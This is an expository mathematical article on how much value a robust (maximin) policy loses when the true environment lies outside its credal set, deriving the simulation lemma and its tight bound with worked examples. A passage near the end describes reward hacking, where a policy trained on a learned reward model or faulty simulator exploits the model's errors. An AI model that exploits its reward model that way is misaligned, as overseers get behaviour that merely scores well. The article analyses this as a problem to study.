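# How much value a robust policy loses when the true environment lies just outside its credal set

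## Choosing by the worst case over a set of models, and what happens when the set misses the truth

A credal set is a set of probability models that a decision-maker takes seriously when the evidence does not single out one of them. A cautious decision-maker can find each option's worst case, meaning its lowest expected value over the set, and pick the option whose worst case is highest. Economists, statisticians, operations researchers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn to act from rewards) use versions of this rule, though operations researchers usually call the set an uncertainty set or ambiguity set. If the true model is in the set, the rule guarantees that the chosen option's expected value is at least as high as its worst case.

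Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, write that guarantee as an implication whose premise is that the truth lies in the set. When the truth lies outside the set, nothing follows, however close it is to the boundary. But the boundary of a credal set rarely justifies such a sharp cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) raises the objection to the whole approach that it is odd to refuse to name one exact probability and then name an exact interval. If 0.40 is a serious candidate, 0.399 can hardly be absurd. So it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens as the truth moves away from the set.

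### A bet with one unknown probability

A decision-maker chooses between a sure payment of 0.39 and a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. They are unsure of the event's probability p, but consider every value from 0.4 to 0.6 plausible. The bet's expected value is p, so its worst case over this set is 0.40, which is more than 0.39. Maximin choice selects the option with the highest minimum expected value, so the decision-maker takes the bet, and 0.40 is the robust value.

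Suppose that p is really 0.37. The distance from a point to a set is the distance to the set's nearest member, here 0.4, so the truth is at distance δ = 0.03. The bet is worth 0.37, which is 0.03 less than the guarantee. The shortfall shrinks gradually as p approaches the interval, and at p = 0.399 it is only 0.001. Distance limits the loss but doesn't determine it, because at p = 0.63 the truth is just as far from the set and the bet is worth far more than the guaranteed 0.40.

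If the stakes are multiplied by 100, the guarantee becomes 40, the actual value 37 and the gap 3, while the distance from the true environment to the credal set is still 0.03. Converting an error in a probability into an amount of money or reward therefore requires knowing the stakes.

With more than two outcomes, one number p no longer describes the error. The usual measure is then the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Two coins that land heads with probability 0.40 and 0.37 are at τ = 0.03. Adding up the differences outcome by outcome gives 0.03 for heads and 0.03 for tails, 0.06 in all. That sum is the ℓ1 distance, and τ is half of it. For any payoff f and any two distributions P and Q,

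|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ (max f − min f) · τ(P, Q).

The inequality holds because turning Q into P means moving a total probability of τ from some outcomes to others, and each unit moved changes the expected payoff by at most the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The bet with a prize of 100 reaches this limit, losing 3 with a payoff range of 100 and τ = 0.03. A lottery with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 can lose less. If the true model differs from Q only by moving 0.03 of probability from the prize of 50 to the prize of 0, the expected value drops by 1.50, half of what the inequality allows. Only the range of payoffs matters, because adding a constant to every payoff leaves both sides of the inequality unchanged.

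### Two ways to count the loss

In the first version of the bet, the decision-maker expected at least 0.40 and got 0.37. This is a guarantee shortfall of 0.03, the amount by which the actual value falls below the robust value. Regret is how far the actual value falls below the best value attainable in the true environment. It was only 0.02 here, because the best available choice, the sure payment, would have brought 0.39. A few variations on the bet, all with the set from 0.4 to 0.6, show how the two losses differ.

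| Sure payment | True p | Maximin choice | Robust value | Actual value | Guarantee shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.37 | bet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | bet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | sure payment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.39 | 0.63 | bet | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the truth is inside the set and the guarantee holds, yet the regret is the largest in the table. This regret comes from the caution of the maximin rule, not from a misspecified set. The phrase "value error" is best avoided because it can lead readers to mistake a bound on the shortfall for a bound on regret. They would then think that maximin choice is nearly optimal whenever the truth is near the set, but the third row is a counterexample even though the truth is inside the set.

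Operations researchers use the term "out-of-sample disappointment" in two ways. In *From Data to Decisions* (2017), it is the probability that the actual cost exceeds the predicted cost. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) uses it for the size of that excess as a fraction of the predicted cost. This second measure is close to guarantee shortfall, and for the first bet it would be 0.03/0.40, or 7.5 per cent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative version of regret, the total reward a learner forgoes over time compared with an optimal policy.

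Regret can be used to choose an option as well as to evaluate one. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest, because Abraham Wald's worst-case rule seemed too pessimistic. The two rules lead to different choices in the third row. The largest regret is 0.15 for the sure 0.45 (if p is 0.6) and 0.05 for the bet (if p is 0.4), so the bet is the better choice under Savage's rule.

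### Many decisions in a row

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly. In each state, the decision-maker picks an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and it may randomize and may depend on everything that has happened so far. Its value is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so 1/(1 − γ) roughly measures how far ahead the decision-maker looks.

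*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a small example. From a starting state, the decision-maker pulls one of two levers. The left lever leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, and the right lever reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The credal set contains only p = 0 and p = 1, so one lever always leads to the good state and the other never does, but the decision-maker does not know which.

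Someone who flips a fair coin before every pull reaches the good state half the time under either model, which gives a value of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A better policy is to flip the coin only for the first pull, see which lever works, and pull that one from then on. This puts only the first pull at risk, and its worst-case value is 4.29, the robust value for this set.

Suppose now that p is really 0.1, so the right lever works nine times in ten and the truth lies at distance 0.1 from the nearest member of the set. The policy never reconsiders after the first pull, because under both models in the set one pull is enough to identify the better lever. With probability 0.1, that pull now points to the worse lever, and the policy stays with it. The policy's value is 3.60, a shortfall of 0.69. The best policy for p = 0.1 pulls the right lever every time and earns 4.26, so the regret is 0.67. The coin-flipper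 still earns its guaranteed 2.37. The policy with the higher guarantee loses value in a near miss because it relies more on the set, although it still earns more than the coin-flipper. The loss is also much larger than the 0.1 that the one-shot inequality would allow for a single bet with a prize of 1, because errors accumulate over the steps. How fast they can accumulate needs a separate derivation.

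The set could reasonably have included the values between 0 and 1, which would have brought the truth inside it. But the robust value would then have fallen from 4.29 to 2.37, because the set would also have contained p = ½, where no policy can do better than even chances. In general, enlarging a set never increases its distance from the truth or raises the guarantee.

The same trade shows up in a property called rectangularity. A set of models is rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of all the others. Picture a van that must cross two bridges. If the chance of a jam on each is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, with no link between them, the set is rectangular. If roadworks on one bridge push traffic onto the other, so that the two chances always sum to 0.4, it is not. The linked set has an expected 0.4 jams per trip, while its rectangular enlargement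 admits a model with 0.6. People accept this extra pessimism for the sake of computation. With a rectangular set the worst case splits into a separate small problem at each state, and one can solve the whole by working backwards. Without rectangularity, as Grand-Clément shows, merely finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. (Grand-Clément also treats a weaker form, in which only the states, and not the actions within a state, vary independently.)

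In the bet and the lever example, the uncertain parameter was itself a probability. Often it is something else, such as a temperature or a friction coefficient, and we then need a bound on how much an error in the parameter can change the probability. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For example, a taxi fare that rises by 2 per kilometre has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Suppose that each degree of running temperature changes a machine's chance of breaking down by at most 0.02. If the true temperature lies 3 degrees outside the credal set, the breakdown probability differs by at most 0.06 from its value at the nearest temperature in the set. If a breakdown costs 500, the expected cost for one period is then off by at most 30. Without such a constant, a small error in temperature can produce a large error in expected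 cost. A machine that never fails below 80 degrees and always fails above 80 will run at 79.9 degrees and break down at 80.1.

### Where the two traditions come from

Credal sets began in philosophy and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* starts with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational state of belief can be a set of probability functions, since the evidence may make any single number arbitrary. Levi wanted the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) still uses "credal set" only for closed, convex sets. The two-member set in the lever example is a credal set only in a looser sense. Peter Walley's 1991 book on statistical reasoning did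 much to make "imprecise probability" the usual name for the field.

The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability assignment supports both preferences. Maximin over the set of possible mixes supports both, because the worst-case probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

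But maximin is only one way to act on a credal set. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) also lists Walley's maximality and Levi's E-admissibility. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one member of the set, so with a sure payment of 0.45 it would allow either choice in the bet above.

Robust Markov decision processes developed separately, because engineers estimate transition probabilities from data and the resulting policies can be very sensitive to errors in the estimates. J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. The modern form comes from Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Both built their sets from statistical confidence regions and found that, for those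 sets, planning against the worst case takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar's report connects the two traditions by taking its theory from economists: Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who axiomatized maximin over a set of priors in 1989, and Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, from whom the term "rectangularity" comes.

### Why the truth may lie outside

Both traditions usually assume that the set contains the truth. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states this assumption next to its definition of a credal set. The assumption can fail simply because there are too few data. A confidence region misses the true parameter with some chosen probability, say one time in twenty, even when every statistical assumption behind it holds. Grand-Clément leaves it as an exercise to prove that the worst-case guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the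 truth. The guarantee can also hold when the set misses the truth, as it does for p = 0.63 in the bet.

A credal set can also be wide in one respect and miss the truth in another. Suppose that whoever filled Ellsberg's urn miscounted, so that it holds 28 red marbles instead of 30. The set allows every mix of blue and yellow, but all its members assign red a probability of exactly 1/3, while a bet on red is really worth 28/90, about 0.31. More draws from the urn would not correct a mistake that every member shares. The same problem arises whenever a parametric family is too simple, for instance when every model in the set treats successive draws as independent and they are not. In Levi's account of belief, such shared assumptions belong to a separate corpus of sentences that the agent takes as certain, and the credal set expresses doubt only about the rest.

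Making the set large enough to be safe often doesn't help. Kurtz and van Parys study what they call wild predictions, which come from modern machine-learning methods that are usually accurate but have provable error bounds far larger than their typical errors. A set wide enough to satisfy those bounds gives a guarantee too weak to use. In their example of siting a hub for customers whose locations follow an uncertain distribution, even a small set of distributions around the forecast leaves a worst-case cost that grows with the size of the region served. Getting a useful guarantee therefore requires a smaller set than the proof supports, with the risk that the truth falls outside it.

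For some agents, any set of models small enough to compute with will leave out the truth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no tractable class of hypotheses can include a complete description of it. The agents in the paper use infra-Bayesianism, a theory of worst-case choice and learning designed for this problem.

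## How a small error in transition probabilities becomes a difference in value

In the lever example, an error of 0.1 in the transition probabilities cost the robust policy 0.69. To see how large such a loss can get, hold one policy fixed and compare two environments, the true one and a model of it. They share their states, actions and discount factor γ. For every state and action, the two next-state distributions differ by at most τ in total variation, and the two expected rewards differ by at most e. All rewards in both environments lie within a range of width R. Then, from any starting state, the policy's values in the two environments differ by at most

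e/(1 − γ) + γτR/(1 − γ)².

This result is called the simulation lemma because it bounds how far a policy's value in a simulation can be from its value in reality. If the transition error comes from a parameter that is off by δ, and each unit of change in the parameter shifts the next-state distributions by at most L, then τ is at most Lδ. If the rewards are correct, the formula becomes the loss bound B(δ) = γLδR/(1 − γ)².

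Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the lemma to work out how often a learner must visit a state before its estimates there are good enough for planning. Their version is weaker than the one above. To get values right to within ε, it requires the error in each transition probability to be at most proportional to ε², so halving ε means quartering the allowed error. The square arises because their proof sets aside low-probability transitions and compares the rest by ratio. Comparing whole next-state distributions makes that split unnecessary, and the gap in value then shrinks in proportion to τ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this change to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford.

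### The proof

The Bellman equation writes the value of a state as the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′).

Here r(s) and P(s′|s) already average over the actions the policy may pick in s. (A policy that remembers the past, like the one with the levers, satisfies the same equation once the whole history so far counts as the state.) Put hats on the quantities that belong to the model, subtract its equation from the true one, and add and subtract γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′). The gap then has three parts:

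V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The first part is at most e by assumption.

The second part is γ times the difference between two averages of the same values V, under distributions that differ by at most τ. As in the one-shot bet, that difference is at most τ times the range of V. A value is a discounted sum of rewards, each from a range of width R, so V ranges over at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). The second part is therefore at most γτR/(1 − γ).

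The third part is γ times an average of the gaps at the possible next states. If D is the largest gap at any state, it is at most γD. Since the three limits hold at every state, they hold for the largest gap too:

D ≤ e + γτR/(1 − γ) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

### One factor of the horizon for rewards, two for transitions

Suppose the earlier machine, which runs 3 degrees outside the credal set, earns 500 in every period it runs, with γ = 0.9. It never breaks down at the nearest temperature in the set, but at its true temperature it breaks down with probability 0.06 per period.

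Suppose first that a mechanic repairs every breakdown before the next period starts. Each breakdown then costs 500 once, as in the earlier case, so the reward error is again the expected loss per period, e = 30. This loss recurs every period, but a breakdown has no effect on later periods, so the total loss is 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300.

Now suppose that a broken machine stays broken. A breakdown then ends all later earnings, which are worth up to 5,000, and the same risk recurs every period while the machine runs. The lemma's upper bound on the loss is 0.9 × 0.06 × 500/0.1² = 2,700. The actual loss is 1,753, because the value falls from 5,000 to 500/(1 − 0.9 × 0.94) = 3,247. The same error of 0.06 causes a loss almost six times as large as it did with the mechanic.

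One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted number of steps at which an error can occur, and it applies to errors in both rewards and transitions. The other measures how much future reward can depend on the next state, and it applies only to transition errors. The γ in the numerator is there because a wrong transition first affects the reward one step later.

The power of the horizon in the bound also depends on how the rewards are spread over time. With H undiscounted steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each, Lobel and Parr give the linear bound as eH + τH(H − 1)/2, where the reward term again grows with H and the transition term with H². *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) treats tasks in which the only reward, between 0 and 1, comes at the end. There the reward error counts once, and the transition errors add at most Hτ and never more than 1. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations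 of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, scale the rewards so that a whole episode is worth between 0 and 1. The transition errors then simply add up over the steps, without a second power of H, because the remaining steps can never be worth more than 1. Anyone comparing formulas from different papers has to check whether the reward range refers to one step or to the whole episode.

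For deterministic models, the natural measure of error is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) similarly finds that reward errors are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), while errors in the dynamics are multiplied by both 1/(1 − γ) and a factor that grows with how fast nearby states drift apart.

### Counting the probability that the two processes still share

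The linear bound can exceed the largest possible difference between two values. With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.02 and R = 1, the bound is 198, but two values can differ by at most 100. Lobel and Parr explain that the recursion in the proof counts another τ of misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1.

*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the gap in expected reward at each step into a "response error", from wrong rewards at the right states, and a "state-displacement error", from being in the wrong states. With correct rewards only the displacement remains, so the gap depends on how far apart the two processes' state distributions can be after t steps. Each step adds at most τ to the total variation distance between them, which bounds it by tτ. The gap in value is then at most the sum of γᵗ · tτR over all t, which is γτR/(1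 − γ)², the linear bound again. But a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound tτ is too large once t exceeds 1/τ.

Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For distributions at distance τ, the overlap is exactly 1 − τ. The coins with probabilities 0.40 and 0.37 of heads overlap by 0.37 on heads and 0.60 on tails, for a total of 0.97.

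Both processes start in the same state, so they initially share all their probability mass. Suppose they share mass m after some number of steps. From each state holding this shared mass, the two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − τ, so the processes share at least m(1 − τ) one step later. Mass that stopped being shared earlier may overlap again, but that only adds to the total. After t steps, the processes therefore share at least (1 − τ)ᵗ.

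With τ = 0.01, the distance between the two distributions is at most 0.63 after 100 steps and 0.87 after 200. Adding τ for each step instead gives bounds of 1 and 2.

At step t the expected rewards now differ by at most R[1 − (1 − τ)ᵗ]. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives two geometric series:

R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − τ)) = γτR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γτ)).

For R = 1 this is γτ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γτ)), Lobel and Parr's bound for the case of correct rewards.

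The Bellman equation can give the same result, so recursion as such is not at fault. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, had already reached this expression in 2012 by working backwards through the steps. For a fixed policy their idea comes down to splitting each next-state distribution into a shared part of mass 1 − τ and a stray part of mass τ. The shared part passes on the old gap D, and the stray part costs at most the full range of values, which gives

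D ≤ γτR/(1 − γ) + γ(1 − τ)D.

The earlier proof had γD in place of γ(1 − τ)D. It counted the probability mass τ on which the two models differ twice, once as new error at the current step and once as part of the value gap D carried over from the next step. Mastin and Jaillet's theorem has an extra factor of 2 because it bounds the regret of a policy planned in the wrong model, which involves the value gap between the models for both that policy and the best one.

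### A chain that reaches the bound

Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to show that no tighter bound in γ, τ and R alone is possible. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives 0. In the first environment, each state always leads back to itself. In the second, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability τ and otherwise back to itself, while state 2 still always leads to itself. Starting from state 1, the value is 1/(1 − γ) in the first environment and 1/(1 − γ(1 − τ)) in the second. The difference equals the bound. The machine that stays broken is this chain with R = 500 and τ = 0.06.

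The bound can also be read as a shortening of the chain's effective horizon. Discounting by γ is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − γ at every step. The leak raises that probability to 1 − γ + γτ, so the effective horizon shrinks from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ + γτ). At γ = 0.99, an error of one percentage point in a single transition can cut the horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

To compare the two bounds, factor the linear one out of the tight one:

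γτR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γτ)) = [γτR/(1 − γ)²] · 1/(1 + γτ/(1 − γ)).

When τ is small compared with 1 − γ, the last factor is close to 1. The linear bound is the first term in the expansion of the tight bound in powers of τ. The next term, −γ²τ²R/(1 − γ)³, is negative, and the linear bound always lies above the tight one. Since the chain attains the tight bound, no linear bound with a smaller coefficient can hold for all environments.

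The table uses τ = 0.01, R = 1 and correct rewards. The maximum value, R/(1 − γ), is also the most that any two values can differ.

| γ | Linear bound | Tight bound | Maximum value | Linear bound as share of maximum | Tight bound as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 | 999% | 91% |

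The linear bound becomes vacuous once it reaches the maximum value, which happens when γτ ≥ 1 − γ. The error τ needed for this is 0.11 at γ = 0.9, 0.0101 at γ = 0.99, and about 0.001 at γ = 0.999. When γτ = 1 − γ, the tight bound is exactly half the maximum. The tight bound always stays below the maximum, but a guarantee that allows a loss of 909 out of 1,000 is of little use. No proof can give a smaller bound under the same assumptions, because the chain does lose that much. A bound that stays useful as γ approaches 1 therefore needs a further assumption about the environment.

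### A factor of two between papers

Many papers measure transition error by the ℓ1 distance, ε = 2τ. In Lobel and Parr and in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the transition term is γεR/(2(1 − γ)²), which equals γτR/(1 − γ)². The two measures are easy to confuse. At γ = 0.9 and R = 1, an error of τ = 0.01 allows a gap of 0.90. Entering 0.01 for ε gives 0.45, which is too low to be a valid bound, and entering the ℓ1 distance of 0.02 for τ gives 1.80.

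Some papers also leave out the ½, which is not necessarily a mistake. If rewards are known only to lie between −R_max and R_max, their range is 2R_max, and the 2 cancels the ½. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the bound without the ½ is valid but twice as large as necessary.

### How far below the bound actual cases fall

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, measured both the bound and the actual error in a small model of bus engine maintenance. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 per period and moves it to high mileage with probability 0.5. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and replacing an engine costs 0.5 and resets the mileage to low. With γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage. Its value is 5.34 starting from low mileage and 4.31 starting from high mileage.

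Rawat estimated the transition probabilities from random samples, 200 times for each sample size, and solved the estimated models. With 25 samples for each state and action, the optimal value was off by 0.50 on average, and the average bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the average error was 0.036 and the average bound was 1.02. The error was within the bound for all 1,600 estimated models, but the average bound was about 28 times the average error at these two sample sizes. Every estimated model led to the optimal policy, so there was no regret.

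Part of the factor of 28 comes from the conventions just described, because Rawat's formula has no ½ and uses the largest reward, 1, instead of the range, 1.5. The average ℓ1 error with 25 samples was 0.156, so τ = 0.078. With R = 1.5, the linear bound is 10.5, still far above 0.50, and the tight bound is about 6.2.

An exact version of the lemma shows where the rest comes from. Jamieson, in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington, writes the gap as

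γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V,

where I is the identity matrix. The factor (P − P̂)V is, for each state, the error in the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix contains the discounted number of visits that the policy pays to each state in the model. In the engine problem the only transition left to chance is the wear on a low-mileage engine. If the model puts its probability at 0.578 instead of 0.5, the policy visits the low-mileage state 6.6 times in discounted terms. The misplaced 0.078 moves between two states whose values differ by only 1.03. Together this makes 0.9 × 6.58 × 0.078 × 1.034 = 0.48. The linear bound has 10 in place of the 6.6 visits and 15 in place of the difference of 1.03. Most of the slack is in the second of these: replacing an engine is cheap compared with the worst future the reward range permits.

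The lever example is similar. With τ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the linear bound is 9.0 and the tight bound is 4.74. Both exceed the 4.29 that the policy was supposed to guarantee, so neither bound on its own preserves any of the guarantee. The actual loss was 0.69. Of this, 0.38 comes from later pulls on the better lever, which fail one time in ten. Each failure loses one reward and then leads back to the start, so these failures behave like reward errors. The other 0.31 comes from the one-in-ten chance that the first pull points permanently to the worse lever.

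Both examples are small, and neither contains a trap like state 2 of the chain. If one wrong transition is irreversible, the actual difference in value can be close to the tight bound, and for the permanently broken machine it equals the bound.

### Errors in the rewards

With correct transitions, a reward error of e changes the value by at most e/(1 − γ). This bound is a fraction e/R of the maximum value, R/(1 − γ), whatever the horizon. If every reward is off by 1 per cent of the range, the value is off by at most 1 per cent of its range, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999. The value depends only on expected rewards, so noise around a correct average does not change it.

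When both kinds of error are present, Lobel and Parr's full bound, scaled to a range of R, is

R/(1 − γ) − (R − e)/(1 − γ(1 − τ)).

The reward error increases the difference in value by e/(1 − γ + γτ), which is less than e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 with R = 1 and e = τ = 0.01, the total difference is 50.3, which is 0.5 more than with correct rewards, whereas the linear formula adds 1. The increase is smaller in the chain because the reward error counts only while the process is in the rewarding state, and the process often leaves that state before the error has added much.

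The number e is the largest error over all states and actions, and a small average error does not guarantee a small error in value. Suppose a reward function is exact in 999 of 1,000 states and too high by 1 in the other. At γ = 0.99, it overvalues a policy that stays in that state forever by 100. Using the average error of 0.001 in place of e would give a gap of only 0.1.

This matters most when the reward is itself learned, for example by fitting a reward model to people's preferences between outputs. A policy trained on such a model can exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) treats this as the same problem as exploiting a faulty simulator. Its version of the lemma replaces the largest errors with averages over the states and actions that the policy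 visits, which gives a smaller bound for any given policy. But optimising against a faulty model favours policies that visit the states and actions where the model is wrong, so the averages must be taken over what the optimised policy visits, not what the policy that gathered the data visited.

Their experiments show how large the loss can be. For each of four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, they learned a simulator from a million steps in the task itself and then trained a new policy only in that simulator. The new policy failed in three of the four tasks when a reward-seeking policy had gathered the data and the simulator was fitted to predict them well. It came close to the best possible result in all four when the data came from places where the simulator's errors were largest.

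The version of the bound that uses the largest errors is the convenient one for comparison with a credal set, since it holds for every policy at once, including one chosen because it looked good in the model.

### The scale of the rewards

As with a single bet, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the gap unchanged, since both values rise by c/(1 − γ). Kearns and Singh use this to assume that payoffs are never negative. Because R is the range of the rewards, rewards between 1,000 and 1,001 have R = 1, and a formula that uses the largest reward instead gives a bound about a thousand times too large. If the process can end early, the constant must also be added to the reward of the state that stands for "ended". Otherwise it becomes a bonus for continuing and changes the problem.

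Multiplying every reward by the same number multiplies the values, the gap and the bound by that number. Dividing the linear bound by the maximum value R/(1 − γ) gives γτ/(1 − γ), which does not depend on R.

Adding a constant to every reward changes a loss stated as a percentage of the robust value, even though the shortfall itself stays the same. For example, a shortfall of 1 is 10 per cent of a robust value of 10. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every reward raises the robust value to 100, so the same shortfall becomes 1 per cent.

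The two most extreme rewards set the range R, however rarely they occur. Take an environment with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, where the linear bound is 0.90. If we add one catastrophic state with a reward of −1,000, which the policies under consideration almost never reach, R becomes 1,001 and the linear bound becomes 901 for every policy, including careful ones. A loss near this size is possible, because an error of τ = 0.01 with no further detail is compatible with a true environment in which each step leads to the catastrophe with probability 0.01. If the catastrophe is permanent, the loss would be 827.

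More detailed knowledge can lower the bound, because the second step of the proof used R/(1 − γ) in place of the range of V. If the catastrophe costs 1,000 once and then ends the process, with rewards of 0 from then on, values range over at most 1,010 instead of 10,010, and the bound falls from 901 to 91. If, in addition, a careful policy keeps the values of all other states within 12 of each other under the model, and the probability of entering the catastrophe is off by at most one in a million, the bound for that policy is 0.9 × (0.01 × 12 + 0.000001 × 1,010)/0.1, or about 1.1. Almost all of the drop from 91 to 1.1 comes from stating the error in the one dangerous transition separately from the error in all the others.

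## From the nearest model in the set to a bound for the robust policy

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two environments. A credal set may hold infinitely many models, but the worst-case guarantee covers all of them, so applying the lemma once, to the true environment and the model nearest it, is enough.

### The bound and its proof

Write V(π, θ) for the value of policy π, from a given start, in the environment that the parameter θ names. Let π_C be the robust policy for the credal set C, and V_C the robust value:

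V_C = max over π of [min over θ in C of V(π, θ)].

Suppose that next-state distributions are L-Lipschitz in the parameter, with the same constant L for every state and action. If the true parameter θ* lies at distance δ from C,

V(π_C, θ*) ≥ V_C − B(δ), with B(δ) = γLδR/(1 − γ)².

To prove this, let θ′ be the member of C nearest to θ*. The robust policy earns at least V_C at every member of C, including θ′. The next-state distributions at θ′ and θ* differ by at most Lδ, so by the simulation lemma the policy's values in the two environments differ by at most B(δ). The policy therefore earns at least V_C − B(δ) in the true environment.

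This guarantee also holds outside the set, but it weakens by γLR/(1 − γ)² for each unit of distance. Nobody who needs the bound knows the distance δ, so in practice they can use it to calculate a value that the policy is still guaranteed to achieve for each distance at which the true environment might lie.

The only fact the proof uses about π_C is that its worst-case value over C is V_C. Any other policy satisfies the same inequality with its own worst-case value in place of V_C, so an engineer can apply the inequality to a controller that is already running. C need not be convex or rectangular. Because the proof uses the lemma only once, Lobel and Parr's tighter expression, with τ = Lδ, can replace B(δ) throughout.

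### What fails without each assumption

The proof picks a member of C nearest to the truth, which exists if C is a closed set of parameter vectors, meaning that it includes its boundary. If C is instead the interval from 0 to 0.05 without the endpoint 0.05, a truth of 0.05 lies outside C at distance 0, and no member is nearest. The bound still holds, because C has members at distances arbitrarily close to δ and B changes continuously. Closedness matters more for whether any member attains a policy's worst case. Grand-Clément proves that some member does if the set is closed and bounded, and that with finitely many states and actions a robust policy exists even if the set is neither. If a planner finds only a policy whose worst case is within 0.1 of the best, the bound weakens by a further 0.1.

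The assumption that rewards are bounded matters much more. Rewards are always bounded in a model with finitely many states and actions, but they may not be if there are infinitely many states. Suppose that an error of size τ sends the process to state n with probability τ/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that state n has a reward of −4ⁿ. The expected loss is τ times the sum of 2ⁿ over all n, which is infinite for any positive τ, however small.

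The bound also assumes that the rewards are known and depend only on the current state and action. In Grand-Clément's notes, they may also depend on the next state. A transition error of τ then also changes the expected reward at the current step by up to τR, and the bound becomes LδR/(1 − γ)². This removes the γ from the numerator, which makes the bound 11 per cent larger at γ = 0.9.

The bound holds only if a constant L exists, and sometimes none does. Suppose that a process collapses with probability √θ at each step, pays 1 a step until then, and that C contains only θ = 0. With γ = 0.9, if the true θ is 0.0001, the collapse probability is 0.01 and the loss is 0.83 out of 10. The loss still goes to zero as θ does, but no fixed multiple of δ can bound it, because the slope of √θ is infinite at zero. If the collapse probability jumps, as it does for the machine that always fails above 80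 degrees, the loss does not go to zero.

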